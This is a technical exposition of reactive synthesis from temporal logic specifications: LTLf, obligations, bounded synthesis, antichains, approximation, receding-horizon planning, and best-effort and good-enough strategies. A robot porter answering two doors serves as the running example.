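Synthesis becomes simpler because acceptance depends on the automaton's state when the trace ends. Tracking sets of states is therefore enough to make the automaton deterministic, without Safra's trees or a parity rule. The goal of the game is then to reach an accepting state, and one backward search from the accepting states solves the game.

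*ltlfsynt*, which is part of the Spot library like ltlsynt, solves the game while it builds the automaton. In an example from its documentation, the tool took under a thousandth of a second to confirm that a two-bit counter eventually returns to zero, whatever its starting value, if the environment increases it at least every other step. The controller has four states.

In the worst case, though, LTLf synthesis is no easier than LTL synthesis. De Giacomo and Vardi proved in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* that it is 2EXPTIME-complete. A 2016 preprint put it in EXPTIME, which can't be right for LTLf in its usual form. The hardness proof for LTL, in which the robot writes out a Turing machine's tape, also works on finite traces. If the machine accepts, the robot can reach an accepting state in finitely many steps, and checking any cell the environment challenges is also finite.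 The time hierarchy theorem therefore rules out a singly exponential algorithm for LTLf too.

De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, note that formulas that only look backwards from the end of the trace have deterministic automata of only singly exponential size. This is because each part of a formula about the past takes one bit to keep up to date, which is also what made w1 easy. The memory task remains hard because its controller still needs 2^(2^n) states, so any purely backward-looking formula for it must be exponentially long.

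Reading a standing instruction over finite traces can also change its meaning. On an infinite trace, GF g1 requires door 1 to be open infinitely often. On a finite trace, GF g1 and FG g1 both require only that door 1 be open at the last step. An agent that used LTLf for a porter's permanent duties would be solving a different, easier problem.

### Prohibitions and one-off duties

A pure safety specification, such as "never open both doors, and answer every request within three steps", leads to the LTLf game with the players' goals reversed, so the robot has to stay out of a trap state forever. A backward search from the trap finds the positions from which it can do this. The automaton may again be doubly exponential in the formula. The lower-bound proof also carries over if the environment writes out the tape and the robot makes the objections.

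The counterpart of a safety property is a guarantee property, which holds when some finite beginning of the trace achieves a goal. (This sense of "guarantee" is separate from the guarantees in a specification.) Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the obligation properties. "Never open both doors, and if anyone ever asks for door 1, open it at least once" is an obligation. "Answer every request" is not, because no finite beginning can settle it either way and each new request creates a new duty.

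Aminof and colleagues introduced a logic in 2025, LTLf+, that makes these distinctions visible. It takes an LTLf formula Φ and says which beginnings of an infinite trace must fulfil it:

| Form | Beginnings that must fulfil Φ | Type of property |
|---|---|---|
| ∀Φ | all | safety |
| ∃Φ | at least one | guarantee |
| ∀∃Φ | infinitely many | recurrence |
| ∃∀Φ | all but finitely many | persistence |

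Combining all four lets LTLf+ express exactly what LTL can. Solving the games for the full logic is PSPACE-complete, even after a tool has built the automaton. Obligations use only the first two rows, and their automata are "weak": no loop contains both accepting and rejecting states, so every run eventually stays among states of one kind. De Giacomo and colleagues show that a program can solve the resulting game in time linear in the game's size. In their experiments, performance was comparable to that of LTLf synthesis, although the whole procedure, including building the automaton, is still 2EXPTIME.

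Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, built a similar method into Spot for ordinary LTL formulas, with substantial gains in speed. They found that at least 262 of the 959 distinct LTL specifications in the synthesis competition's collection (27%) are obligations and so could benefit from the method.

Duret-Lutz and colleagues count 40 obligations among Dwyer's 55 patterns, while De Giacomo and colleagues count 25, although the two papers appeared a month apart and share two authors. For another collection of 25 formulas, they count 16 and 13 respectively. Testing whether an arbitrary formula is an obligation is difficult, so the papers may have used different tests. By either count, the share is well below the "almost all" that Maoz and Ringert report for GR(1), as expected, because GR(1) can also express recurring duties.

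### Who should do the rewriting?

Someone has to put the instruction into the restricted form. If the speaker has to do it, a visitor who wants a door answered must first think of a waiting bit and a condition that recurs infinitely often. This can be hard even for specialists. Bloem and colleagues report that translating the AMBA standard into formulas was not trivial and required extra signals that the standard doesn't mention. The choice of signals also affected speed, and adding one variable for whether the current owner of the bus was still requesting it considerably increased the size of problem they could handle.

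Reading such a specification is easier than writing it. Help-desk staff at Arm, which designed the bus, quickly found errors in a draft. Bloem and colleagues take this as anecdotal evidence that people without training in formal methods can follow the formulas. This suggests that an agent could draft the restricted version and a person could check it, although staff who support chip designers are not representative of the public.

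Patterns spare the speaker some of the work of writing a specification. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, developed two versions of a controller for a Lego forklift to find out what difficulties engineers face. They added the patterns to the specification language so that an engineer could use a familiar phrase and the translator would supply the helper variables. This translation is much safer than translating English into logic, because the pattern and its translation are both formulas, and a program can prove that they require the same thing. For a fixed catalogue of patterns, this has to be done only once.

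An agent given an arbitrary formula can start by checking its syntax. Duret-Lutz and colleagues use simple grammars to recognise safety, guarantee and obligation formulas without analysing what they mean. A formula that fails this test may still be an obligation, in which case the agent only misses a chance to save time. Every obligation has an equivalent formula that passes, but finding it may take work.

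A user can also give examples instead of a formula. The program GR1MINE, by Kouteili and colleagues, learns GR(1) specifications from traces of good and bad behaviour. It keeps the six-part skeleton fixed and uses a solver for Boolean formulas to fill it in. It tries conditions with a single variable first, then longer ones, and varies the number of assumptions and goals. The formula it returns must be true of every good trace and false of every bad one.

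Kouteili and colleagues gave it 20 good and 20 bad traces for each of 120 specifications, with three minutes per specification. They compared it with ATLAS, a more general learner, which they ran once without restrictions and once with a GR(1) template that had recurring goals only:

| Original specifications | GR1MINE | ATLAS, unrestricted | ATLAS, GR(1) template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in GR(1) | 60 | 33 | 22 |
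| 60 outside GR(1) | 38 | 18 | 1 |

Unrestricted ATLAS learned 18 formulas for the second group, 9 of which were unrealizable, whereas all of GR1MINE's were realizable. This is probably because ATLAS doesn't separate assumptions about the environment from guarantees the robot must meet. If people in the examples always leave the doorway, GR1MINE can record this as an assumption, while a learner without the distinction may require the robot to make it happen.

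However, a realizable specification can still be incorrect. Many different formulas separate the same 40 short traces, and for the second group the original specification wasn't in GR(1) form. A porter trained this way might learn "open door 1 whenever door 2 is shut" because no example contradicted it.

For most common patterns, the agent can rewrite the instruction without consulting the speaker. But some demands have no equivalent in the restricted language, such as the two separate conditions about requests that never stop. The agent can still pass the original formula to a full LTL tool, which may take a long time. If it wants to use the fast algorithm instead, the speaker has to agree to a different instruction, because only the speaker knows whether the difference matters.

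## What if the agent looks only for small controllers?

If the speaker won't accept a different instruction, the agent can keep the original formula and limit the size of the controller instead. In bounded synthesis, the agent picks a number k, checks whether any controller with at most k states fulfils the formula, and raises k if none does. Schewe and Finkbeiner proposed the method in *Bounded Synthesis* (2007). They questioned whether an algorithm should consider the huge controllers that the worst case requires, since these probably wouldn't fit in the available memory.

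### An automaton that looks for breaches

The classical algorithm needs a deterministic automaton because the robot can't rely on guesses about the future. Bounded synthesis avoids building one by using the guesses to look for breaches of the instruction. It negates the formula and translates the result into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts exactly the traces that break the instruction. It then treats the marked states as rejecting, so a trace fulfils the instruction if every run of the automaton on that trace visits rejecting states only finitely often. Since every run of this "universal co-Büchi automaton" has to pass, the robot doesn't need to guess the right one. The translation involves one exponential blow-up rather than two.

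The porter's automaton has three states:

- "Watching" is the starting state, and one run stays there forever. If both doors open together, the automaton rejects at once.
- "Door 1 owed" is a rejecting state. A new run branches off into it whenever a request comes at door 1 and the door stays shut in that step. The run remains there while door 1 is shut and ends when it opens.
- "Door 2 owed" works the same way for door 2.

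If the porter ignores a request forever, one run stays in an "owed" state forever, so the trace fails.

### A counter for every pair

To check a proposed controller, the method pairs each controller state with each automaton state that can occur at the same time, and gives each pair a counter. The counter must never fall from one step to the next, and it must rise whenever the automaton enters a rejecting state, including when it re-enters the same one.

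Schewe and Finkbeiner proved that a finite controller is correct exactly when such counters exist. Suppose the counters exist and some run visits rejecting states infinitely often. Because there are only finitely many pairs, the run must go round a loop containing a rejecting state, so the counter at the start of the loop must be larger than itself, which is impossible. Conversely, if there is no such loop, each counter can be the largest number of visits to rejecting states on any path to that pair. This is at most the number of controller states times the number of rejecting states.

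One state is not enough for the porter, because it could react to the current requests but couldn't remember anything. If it always opens door 1 when both visitors press at once, and they press at every step, then "door 2 owed" leads back to itself with the same controller state. Its counter would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. Always choosing door 2 fails for the same reason, and opening neither door fails for both visitors.

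Two states are enough if the controller alternates between the doors and ignores the requests. These counters prove it:

| Controller state | Watching | Door 1 owed | Door 2 owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1's turn (opens door 1) | 0 | 1 | can't occur |
| Door 2's turn (opens door 2) | 0 | can't occur | 1 |

A request for door 1 during door 2's turn leads to "door 1 owed" with counter 1. Door 1 opens at the next step, which ends that run. Four numbers are therefore enough to prove that the controller is correct on every infinite trace. *Encodings of Bounded Synthesis* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2018) works through the same controller for a slightly stricter instruction, in which the door must open at a later step than the request. One counter must then reach 2, because a visitor who presses just as the door opens has to wait for that door's next turn.

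### Searching for the controller and its proof together

Each rule about the counters concerns a single step, so a solver can search for the controller and the counters at the same time. *Synthesis of coordination programs from linear temporal logic* (2019) lists the four unknowns: how the controller changes state, what it outputs, which pairs can occur, and what their counters are.

In the most direct encoding, Faymonville and colleagues turn all four into yes-or-no variables for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values making a Boolean formula true. A two-state porter, with four possible combinations of requests at each step, needs 56 variables: 16 for the changes of state, 16 for the doors, 6 for the pairs and 18 for the counters in binary. Schewe and Finkbeiner also describe a version for SMT solvers, which can handle numbers and functions directly.

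The direct encoding doubles in size with every extra input signal. Faymonville and colleagues avoid this with quantified Boolean formulas, which can express "for all inputs" without listing them. On a simple arbiter, the direct encoding took 1,009 seconds in total to solve every size up to 7 clients, while the quantified encoding took 2.7 seconds for every size up to 8. They also tried formulas that avoid listing the controller's states, but the solvers for those formulas were too weak at the time.

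Proving that no controller of some size exists can take longer than finding a slightly larger one. Finkbeiner and Schewe (2012), in *Bounded synthesis*, measured this for the two-door arbiter. Their controllers need eight states instead of two because each state also has to record the last combination of requests:

| States allowed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller exists? | no | no | no | no | yes |
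| Seconds | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 36 | 7.5 |

The effect was much stronger for an arbiter that doesn't share a clock with its clients. Ruling out 10 states took 19 hours, and the solver gave no answer within 24 hours for any size from 11 to 15. With 16 states allowed, it found a controller in under 8 hours. An agent that ruled out each size before trying the next would have got stuck at 11, while one that doubled the limit k each time would have gone straight from 8, which took a minute to rule out, to 16. BoSy, the tool by Faymonville and colleagues, raises its limit exponentially, so the controller it finds may not be the smallest.

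A long instruction need not be hard for this method. Finkbeiner and Schewe tested it on the dining philosophers, who sit round a table and share a chopstick with each neighbour. In the porter's terms, this is a ring of doors in which no two neighbours may be open together. For 10,000 philosophers, the solver found a four-state strategy in about 70 minutes. For odd numbers it found none with four states but always found one with six. The reason is that in an even ring every second door can open in turn, while an odd ring needs three groups. (Each state also records one input, which doubles two phases to four states and three phases to six.)

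The method also works for two porters who can't share what they see, a case where synthesis is undecidable in general. The solver needs an extra rule that a porter always does the same thing in the same state with the same visible input. Finkbeiner and Schewe's solver found a pair of programs for the two-door arbiter in 78 seconds.

### A size limit can make an easy problem harder

In *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues studied instructions given as deterministic Büchi automata. Deciding whether a controller of any size can satisfy such an instruction takes quadratic time, but deciding whether one with at most k states can do so is NP-complete.

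The proof uses a map of corridors and junctions. At each step a visitor names a corridor, and at the next step the robot must name a junction at one end of it. This is easy for a robot with plenty of states. But if each state always names the same junction, a robot with k states needs k junctions that together touch every corridor. Finding such a set is a well-known NP-complete problem called vertex cover.

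Kupferman and colleagues conclude that one can't expect to do better than brute-force search. NP-completeness shows something weaker, that no polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP, and SAT solvers often rule out huge numbers of candidates at once. Still, the result shows that a size limit saves time if the deterministic automaton is huge and a small controller exists, but may waste time if the automaton is already small.

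It also doesn't help with tasks like the memory task, where every controller needs many states even though a short program would work. In *Bounded Synthesis of Reactive Programs*, Gerstacker, Klein and Finkbeiner (2018) therefore search for programs in a simple imperative language instead of state machines. One of their reasons is that controllers built as state machines often lead to badly structured, unreadable code.

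### When the smallest controller is the wrong one

Small controllers are easier to inspect, and Finkbeiner and Schewe treat small size as a measure of a controller's simplicity and quality. But a small controller can still act needlessly, as the two-state porter does when it keeps opening doors in an empty building. In *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis*, Filiot, Jin and Raskin get a similar result for a single client whose every request must eventually be granted. Their method returns a one-state controller that grants at every step, whether or not there is a request.

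These controllers are correct, so the fault is in the formula. Remembering requests takes extra states, and a search for the smallest controller leaves out anything the formula doesn't require. The agent can therefore test an instruction by showing the speaker the smallest controller and asking whether anything looks wrong. Most people would notice doors swinging in an empty building sooner than a missing clause in a formula.

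The missing clause for door 1 is that it stays shut until a request comes, and that after each opening it stays shut until the next request:

N₁ ∧ G(g1 → X N₁), where N₁ = (¬g1 U r1) ∨ G ¬g1

With this clause for both doors, the smallest controller that works has three states, one more than before. The states are "nobody waiting", "door 1 owed" and "door 2 owed". When a door is owed, the robot opens it next and remembers any new request at the other door.

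The speaker could also give examples of what the robot should do. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) combines a formula with examples, which fix part of the controller, and then tries to complete the controller. One example of the porter standing still when nobody has called would rule out the alternating controller.

The test can reveal only omissions that make the controller smaller. If the formula leaves out a demand that the smallest controller meets anyway, the speaker will see nothing wrong.

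### Limiting the counters instead

The agent can also limit how high the counters may go without limiting the number of states. The porter's counter for "door 1 owed" rises by one at each step the door stays shut, so a limit of c sets a deadline, and the door must open within c steps of the request. As before, the porter can't guarantee c = 0 but can guarantee c = 1 by alternating.

A limit therefore turns "eventually" into "within c steps", which is a safety property, so the automaton is much easier to make deterministic. Tracking only sets of states isn't enough on infinite traces, so Filiot and colleagues also record, for each state in the set, the highest number of visits to rejecting states on any run now in that state. The robot loses if any of these numbers exceeds the limit. This gives a safety game, which doesn't need Safra's trees or a parity rule.

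The new instruction is stricter than the old one, but the agent can still fulfil any realizable instruction if it keeps raising the limit. This is because every realizable LTL formula has a finite controller that fulfils it, and that controller's counters have a maximum.

The game can still be very large because each automaton state has its own counter. Filiot and colleagues reduce the work by noting that if the robot can win from one position, it can also win from any position where no counter is higher. An algorithm can therefore store only the highest winning positions. This set is called an antichain because no member is at least as high as another in every counter.

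If the porter's deadline is 10 steps, there are 121 combinations of how long each door has been owed, from "not at all" to 10 steps. The porter can win from all of them except (10, 10), where both doors must open at once. The antichain for these 120 winning positions has only two members, (10, 9) and (9, 10), and it would still have two if the deadline were 1,000 steps.

Filiot and colleagues tested their tool, Acacia, against an earlier one called Lily:

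- No example needed a limit above 3, although the theoretical maximum is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.
- On a scheduler with four or more clients, Lily hadn't finished after an hour. Acacia's fastest variant took 0.04 seconds to solve the game for four clients and 2.35 seconds for seven.
- Building the automaton for seven clients took 26.5 seconds, so the first translation had become slower than solving the game.

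These were small examples that came with Lily, so they give little evidence of how high the limit has to be in general. Ehlers's *Symbolic Bounded Synthesis* uses binary decision diagrams instead of antichains to store the positions.

### Solving an instruction in parts

Safety games also let the agent split a long instruction into parts. In each part's game, the agent can list every safe move in each position. Filiot and colleagues call this list a master plan. The porter's plan for door 1 is "open door 1 if its request has waited 10 steps, and otherwise do anything", and the plan for door 2 is the same. To combine these plans with the ban on opening both doors, the algorithm keeps only the moves that the plans and the ban all allow. It then removes any move that could lead to a position with no moves left, such as (10, 10).

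No such list of allowed moves exists for an instruction to do something "eventually" without a deadline, because waiting one more step is always harmless but waiting forever breaks the instruction.

Filiot and colleagues used this method on a buffer that connects two senders with up to seven receivers. Even with two receivers, the standard tool couldn't build an automaton for the whole specification. With seven, the automata for the parts had 2,399 states in total, and the finished controller had 149. The solving time depended on the order of combination. Solving the games took 28 minutes in an order chosen by hand and 39 minutes when the tool combined all the parts at once. When it combined them in pairs, it hadn't finished after an hour.

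### What "none of size k" means

The counters prove that any controller the search finds is correct, regardless of how the solver found it. If the search finds none with k states, a correct controller may still exist, but it must have more than k states.

In principle, the agent can prove that no controller exists by failing to find one at every size up to a known limit. Finkbeiner and Schewe show that if an automaton with n states accepts any controller, it accepts one whose number of states is at most (n!)² times the number of input combinations. For the porter, this limit is 36 × 4 = 144 states. For an automaton with 20 states and the same inputs, it is about 2 × 10^37. Since n can itself be exponential in the length of the formula, the limit is doubly exponential, and an agent will rarely be able to reach it.

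It is usually better to search for a counterstrategy at the same time. Filiot and colleagues run the same procedure with the roles swapped and the formula negated, so that the environment needs the strategy. BoSy also runs both searches in parallel. For every LTL formula, one side has a finite winning strategy, so one of the searches must eventually succeed. The counterstrategy for "open door 1 exactly when a request will come at the next step" only needs to remember whether the door was open. Acacia settled each of the four unrealizable examples in Lily's collection within a few hundredths of a second, once it had built their automata.

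But the smallest counterstrategy can be huge too. When time runs out, the agent may have a controller, a counterstrategy or neither. If it has neither, it can truthfully report only that it hasn't found an answer yet. The same goes for an agent that relies on a reasoning model's guesses.

### Assuming that the environment is small as well

Kupferman and colleagues also require the robot to obey only against environments with at most m states, which makes more instructions realizable. An environment with one state always does the same thing, so the visitor at door 1 either presses at every step or never presses. The porter sees at step 0 which visitor it has and can then open the door exactly one step before each request, which is impossible against visitors in general.

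The order of moves now matters even more. Suppose the robot has to set the door before it sees the first request. It should keep the door open if the visitor always presses, and shut if the visitor never does. Because it must choose before it knows which, no single strategy works for both, but neither visitor alone can defeat every strategy. Kupferman and colleagues prove that for every limit m there are instructions like this, where the robot has no winning strategy and the environment has no counterstrategy within the limit. A parallel search for the two could then find neither, however long it ran.

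Limiting the environment doesn't make the computation any easier either. For instructions given as deterministic Büchi automata, the usual check of a finished controller takes linear time, but checking it against all environments with at most m states is co-NP-complete. Finding a controller seems to require additional computation that is doubly exponential in m. The additional computation is only exponential in m for a class of liveness properties that remain true whatever happens first, such as "door 1 opens infinitely often", because the robot can spend as long as it likes learning how the environment behaves before it has to carry out the instruction.

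The guarantee is also weaker because it assumes a limit on the environment's states, which is hard to check. People can judge whether "nobody blocks a doorway forever" is reasonable for their building, but nobody can count the states of a crowd of visitors. A visitor who behaves regularly for 99 steps and then does something new needs about 100 states, and the robot can't detect the change before it happens. A very low limit can exclude even ordinary behaviour. A visitor who watches the door and then does the opposite needs only two states, and defeats the porter that was proved correct against every one-state environment.

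## What if the agent works from a simplified instruction?

A porter robot that plans only for simple visitors has in effect swapped its instruction for an easier one. It can also simplify in many other ways, such as dropping some of the rules, replacing "eventually" with a deadline, or planning only a few steps ahead. An answer for the simplified instruction may not hold for the original, depending on whether the change made the instruction stricter or looser.

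### Two rules of approximation

A formula ψ is stronger than φ if every trace that fulfils ψ also fulfils φ. In that case φ is weaker than ψ.

If a stronger formula is realizable, any controller that realizes it also realizes the original. Whatever the environment does, the controller produces a trace that satisfies the stronger formula, and every such trace also satisfies the original.

If a weaker formula is unrealizable, so is the original. The environment has a counterstrategy that violates the weaker formula whatever the agent does, and any trace that violates the weaker formula also violates the original. The agent can show the speaker this counterstrategy as proof that the original is unrealizable.

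The other two outcomes prove nothing, as the porter's case shows:

| Original instruction | Simplified version | Answer for the simplified version | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer every request, never open both doors | answer within three steps (stronger) | realizable | the original is realizable, with the same controller |
| answer every request, never open both doors | answer in the same step (stronger) | unrealizable | nothing; the original is realizable |
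| answer in the same step, never open both doors, ring a bell once everybody on the list has come in | leave out the bell (weaker) | unrealizable | the original is unrealizable |
| answer in the same step, never open both doors | leave out requests at door 2 (weaker) | realizable | nothing; the original is unrealizable |

The bell example is useful for an agent with a hundred standing orders. To prove that it can't obey all of them, it only has to find a few that conflict.

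The agent must know whether the simplified instruction ψ is stronger or weaker than the original φ. To confirm that ψ is at least as strong, it can check that no trace satisfies ψ and violates φ, which is a satisfiability problem. Often the form of the change is enough to tell, but strengthening an assumption weakens the specification as a whole. Suppose the instruction assumes that nobody blocks a doorway forever, and the agent replaces this with "every visitor leaves within three steps". A controller for the new specification may fail when a visitor stays longer. If the agent instead replaced every "eventually" in the formula with "within three steps", it would change both the assumptions and the guarantees. The result would be neither stronger nor weaker than the original, so no answer about it would prove anything about the original.

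If the agent sets a deadline only for its own duties, the resulting formula is stronger but may be unrealizable, however long the deadline. A visitor can stand in doorway 2 for a thousand steps before leaving, and door 1 has to stay shut all that time. Bounded synthesis avoids this problem when the formula assumes that visitors eventually leave, because its counters then track how often the doorways have cleared while a request was waiting, instead of the number of steps. The rule about stronger formulas also applies when an author rewrites an instruction in GR(1) by strengthening it, as can be done with Streett conditions.

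One of the two checks that Gacek and colleagues use tests whether the agent can keep responding for n steps. Written out, it alternates n times between "for every input" and "there is a response", which solvers can't handle even for small n. For speed, Gacek and colleagues replaced it with a stricter check, which requires every permitted run of up to n steps to have a continuation. The original only required the agent to have some safe way of responding. A specification that passes the stricter check is still realizable, but failing no longer proves that it is unrealizable, because the agent may have been able to avoid the run that gets stuck. They found no such false alarms in their case studies.

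### Cheap tests for instructions that nobody can obey

An agent can also simplify the problem by assuming it has an advantage that it actually lacks. If it couldn't obey the instruction even with that advantage, it can't obey it without the advantage.

The easiest test to pass is satisfiability, where the agent may choose what the visitors do. Strong satisfiability is harder to pass because the agent doesn't control the visitors, though it knows in advance everything they will do. Formally, an instruction is strongly satisfiable if, for every sequence of requests, some sequence of door movements fulfils the instruction.

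*Complexity of Checking Strong Satisfiability of Reactive System Specifications* (Shimakawa, Hagihara and Yonezaki, 2014) gives the example of a door with an "open" button and a "close" button. If someone pushes "open", the door must eventually open, and while someone pushes "close", it must stay shut. This instruction is satisfiable, since people may never push "close". It isn't strongly satisfiable, because someone may push "open" once and hold "close" down forever, and then no controller could follow both rules, even with perfect foresight. If the rule for "close" requires only that the door eventually closes, the instruction becomes both strongly satisfiable and realizable.

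The test builds the usual guessing automaton for the formula, deletes the door movements so that the automaton guesses those too, and checks whether it accepts every sequence of requests. Shimakawa and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. It is therefore harder than satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete, and no harder than realizability. But the test may save only memory, and not time, on the hardest formulas, because a program with an exponential amount of memory can run for doubly exponential time, and nobody has proved that EXPSPACE is smaller than 2EXPTIME.

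According to Shimakawa and colleagues, many unrealizable specifications that come up in practice also fail this test. An instruction that passes may still require foresight. For example, the rule "open door 1 exactly when a request will come at the next step" is strongly satisfiable, because a porter with a timetable of all future requests could follow it, but it is unrealizable, because a porter without the timetable could not.

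### Planning a few steps at a time

An agent can keep the instruction unchanged and plan only a short way ahead. It carries out the beginning of the plan, checks its new situation and plans again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control.

An agent that works from a simplified instruction can reach a state where it can no longer comply with the full one. Suppose that each door must open within three steps of a request, and that the porter plans one step at a time and opens a door only when it has to. Two visitors request different doors at step 0. The porter can wait through steps 0, 1 and 2 without breaking any rule, but at step 3 both doors are due and it may open only one. It then breaks the instruction even though each of its one-step plans was correct.

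The remedy is to add a condition Φ, called an invariant, that is true at the start and that every short plan must keep true. For the porter, Φ can be "no two waiting requests reach their last permitted step at the same time". With this extra rule, the porter only needs to look one step ahead.

Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray (2010), in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning*, turned the idea into a general method for a robot that must keep returning to some goal. The robot's designer sorts the possible states into sets W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, where W₀ contains the goal states and the others are ordered by distance from it. For each set Wᵢ, the designer picks a closer set Wⱼ as the next intermediate goal. The short instruction for a robot whose state v is in Wᵢ is

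(v ∈ Wᵢ ∧ Φ ∧ E) → (G Φ ∧ S ∧ F(v ∈ Wⱼ))

E stands for the assumptions about the environment and S for the safety rules. If every short instruction is realizable, the robot obeys the original one. It keeps the safety rules throughout, and each stretch ends in a set closer to the goal. There are finitely many sets, so it eventually reaches the goal. Φ is still true at the end of each stretch, so the next short instruction always applies. Together, the short instructions require more than the original, since Φ and the intermediate goals are not in the original, so this is another case of working from a stronger formula.

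Simplifying the instruction can greatly reduce the computation needed. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a self-driving car on a road network of 282 cells, each of which may contain an obstacle. The car's position and the obstacles together give 282 × 2^282 states, or about 10^87. With a horizon of two sets, no short problem had more than 4,608 states, and solving one took about 1.5 seconds on a laptop of the time. The invariant was roughly that obstacles don't surround the car, and that the car is outside its lane only if something blocks the lane.

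Somebody has to find such an invariant, which requires insight into the particular problem, though software can compute some of the ingredients once it has the others. Shorter horizons make the problems smaller, but a horizon that is too short usually makes some of them unrealizable. For some realizable instructions, no choice of sets, horizon and invariant works, so failure doesn't prove that the instruction is unrealizable, as is usual with a stronger formula. *Online Horizon Selection in Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* makes the method more flexible by giving each stretch several possible intermediate goals, and the robot chooses among them at runtime based on what it perceives.

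### Best effort

An agent looking for a plan that is guaranteed to work may learn that none exists, but doing nothing is rarely the right response. Suppose a robot has to let the caretaker in and then lock both doors, and somebody is standing in doorway 2. The task is unrealizable, because that person may never move and so no plan can guarantee success. The robot may still succeed if it waits and locks up when the doorway clears, whereas it will certainly fail if it switches itself off.

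In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin call a strategy best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it. One strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more.

*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) gives an equivalent description for tasks that end. After any history of events, a best-effort agent guarantees success if it still can. If it can't but success is still possible, it acts so that some responses from the environment would lead to success. If success is impossible, it may take any legal action. Best-effort strategies always exist, and if some strategy guarantees success, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that do.

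The algorithm solves two games on the same automaton, an adversarial one in which the environment is the agent's opponent and a cooperative one in which the environment helps the agent. The agent follows its winning strategy from the adversarial game wherever one exists, and otherwise follows its strategy from the cooperative game.

The agent has to keep its assumptions separate from its goal, although for ordinary synthesis it can combine them as "if the assumptions hold, then the goal". Aminof and colleagues show why with the example of the droid C-3PO, who must load boxes at a space port and wants to avoid being dismantled before a rescue. The port is known to dismantle any droid that stops loading while boxes are waiting. With the combined goal, loading nothing counts as best effort, because we can imagine a port that breaks its own rules by sparing an idle droid but follows them when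 it dismantles one that starts loading and runs out of time. At that port, idleness satisfies the "if … then" formula because the assumption is false, even though an idle droid is certain to be dismantled under the port's real rules.

A "best-effort" strategy can also guarantee very little. Under the rule that requires the porter to foresee requests, every strategy is best-effort. Whatever the porter does with the door, some possible visitor would happen to do what the rule requires, and no strategy succeeds against every visitor that another strategy succeeds against plus at least one more.

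### Good enough in hindsight

Almagor and Kupferman set a higher standard in *Good-Enough Synthesis*. They call a sequence of inputs hopeful if some sequence of outputs would fulfil the instruction when paired with it. A strategy is good enough if it fulfils the instruction on every hopeful sequence, so the agent may fail only where even an agent that knew all the inputs in advance could not have succeeded.

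Some instructions that seem to need foresight turn out to have good-enough strategies:

GF(g1 ∧ X r1) ∧ GF(¬g1 ∧ X ¬r1)

This requires the porter, infinitely often, to have door 1 open one step before a request and, infinitely often, to have it shut one step before a step without a request. It is unrealizable, because visitors may never come. But the porter can open the door whenever there is no request and shut it whenever there is one. This meets the requirement on a hopeful sequence, where requests start and stop infinitely often, because the door is open one step before each start and shut one step before each stop.

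Best-effort strategies always exist, but good-enough ones don't. An instruction is strongly satisfiable if every sequence of inputs is hopeful. A good-enough strategy for such an instruction has to succeed on every sequence, so it exists only if the instruction is realizable in the ordinary sense. The stricter rule, "open door 1 exactly when a request will come at the next step", has no good-enough strategy because it is strongly satisfiable but not realizable.

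Every good-enough strategy is also best-effort, at least when the agent makes no assumptions about the environment. If the agent can still guarantee success after some history, every continuation is hopeful, so a good-enough strategy succeeds on all of them. If success is merely possible, some continuation is hopeful, and a good-enough strategy succeeds on that one. The converse is false. Suppose the porter must infinitely often open door 1 in a step with a request, and infinitely often keep it shut in a step without one. A porter that opens the door exactly when a request comes is good enough. A porter that ignores requests and opens the door on even steps is still best-effort, even though it fails with visitors who come only on odd steps. The two notions differ because dominance compares strategies against environments that react, including a visitor who would make the attentive porter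 fail and the inattentive one succeed, while hopefulness compares them on fixed sequences of events.

Almagor and Kupferman point out that the agent doesn't know whether it is succeeding. They add flags to the controller, such as a green one that goes up once events have made success certain and a red one for when success has become impossible for any agent. They also let whoever writes the instruction split it into a strong part, which the agent must always fulfil, and a weak part, which needs only a good-enough strategy.

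The porter's instruction needs this split. If it is to answer in the same step and never open both doors, the sequence becomes hopeless as soon as both visitors press at the same time. From then on, a good-enough porter has no obligations and may even open both doors. To prevent this, whoever writes the instruction can put the ban on opening both doors in the strong part and the whole instruction in the weak part. The weak part has to repeat the ban. Otherwise every sequence would count as hopeful, because a porter could answer everyone by opening both doors, and no strategy would fulfil the two parts together. If the strong part also requires an answer within one step, the porter answers everyone immediately until both visitors press at the same time, and may make people wait a step after that.

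### Breaking some rules and keeping others

Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu take a different approach in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*. The author divides the instruction into hard rules, which the controller must always keep, and soft rules of the form G φ, which it should keep as far as possible. Each soft rule gets a value made of three digits:

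| How far the controller keeps the rule G φ | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| always | G φ | (1, 1, 1) |
| always from some point on | F G φ | (1, 1, 0) |
| infinitely often | G F φ | (1, 0, 0) |
| not even that | none | (0, 0, 0) |

The values of several soft rules are added digit by digit. Totals are compared by their first digit, and each later digit matters only if all the earlier ones are tied.

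Their example, a restaurant robot with two tables, poses the same problem as the porter. Suppose the ban on opening both doors is hard, while "answer door 1 in the same step" and "answer door 2 in the same step" are soft. A porter that alternates keeps each soft rule infinitely often and scores (2, 0, 0). One that always favours door 1 always keeps one rule, never keeps the other, and scores (1, 1, 1). The alternating porter wins if the author reads the digits from left to right, and the other wins if the author reads them in reverse. The order therefore determines whether the preferred porter treats visitors equally or serves one of them perfectly.

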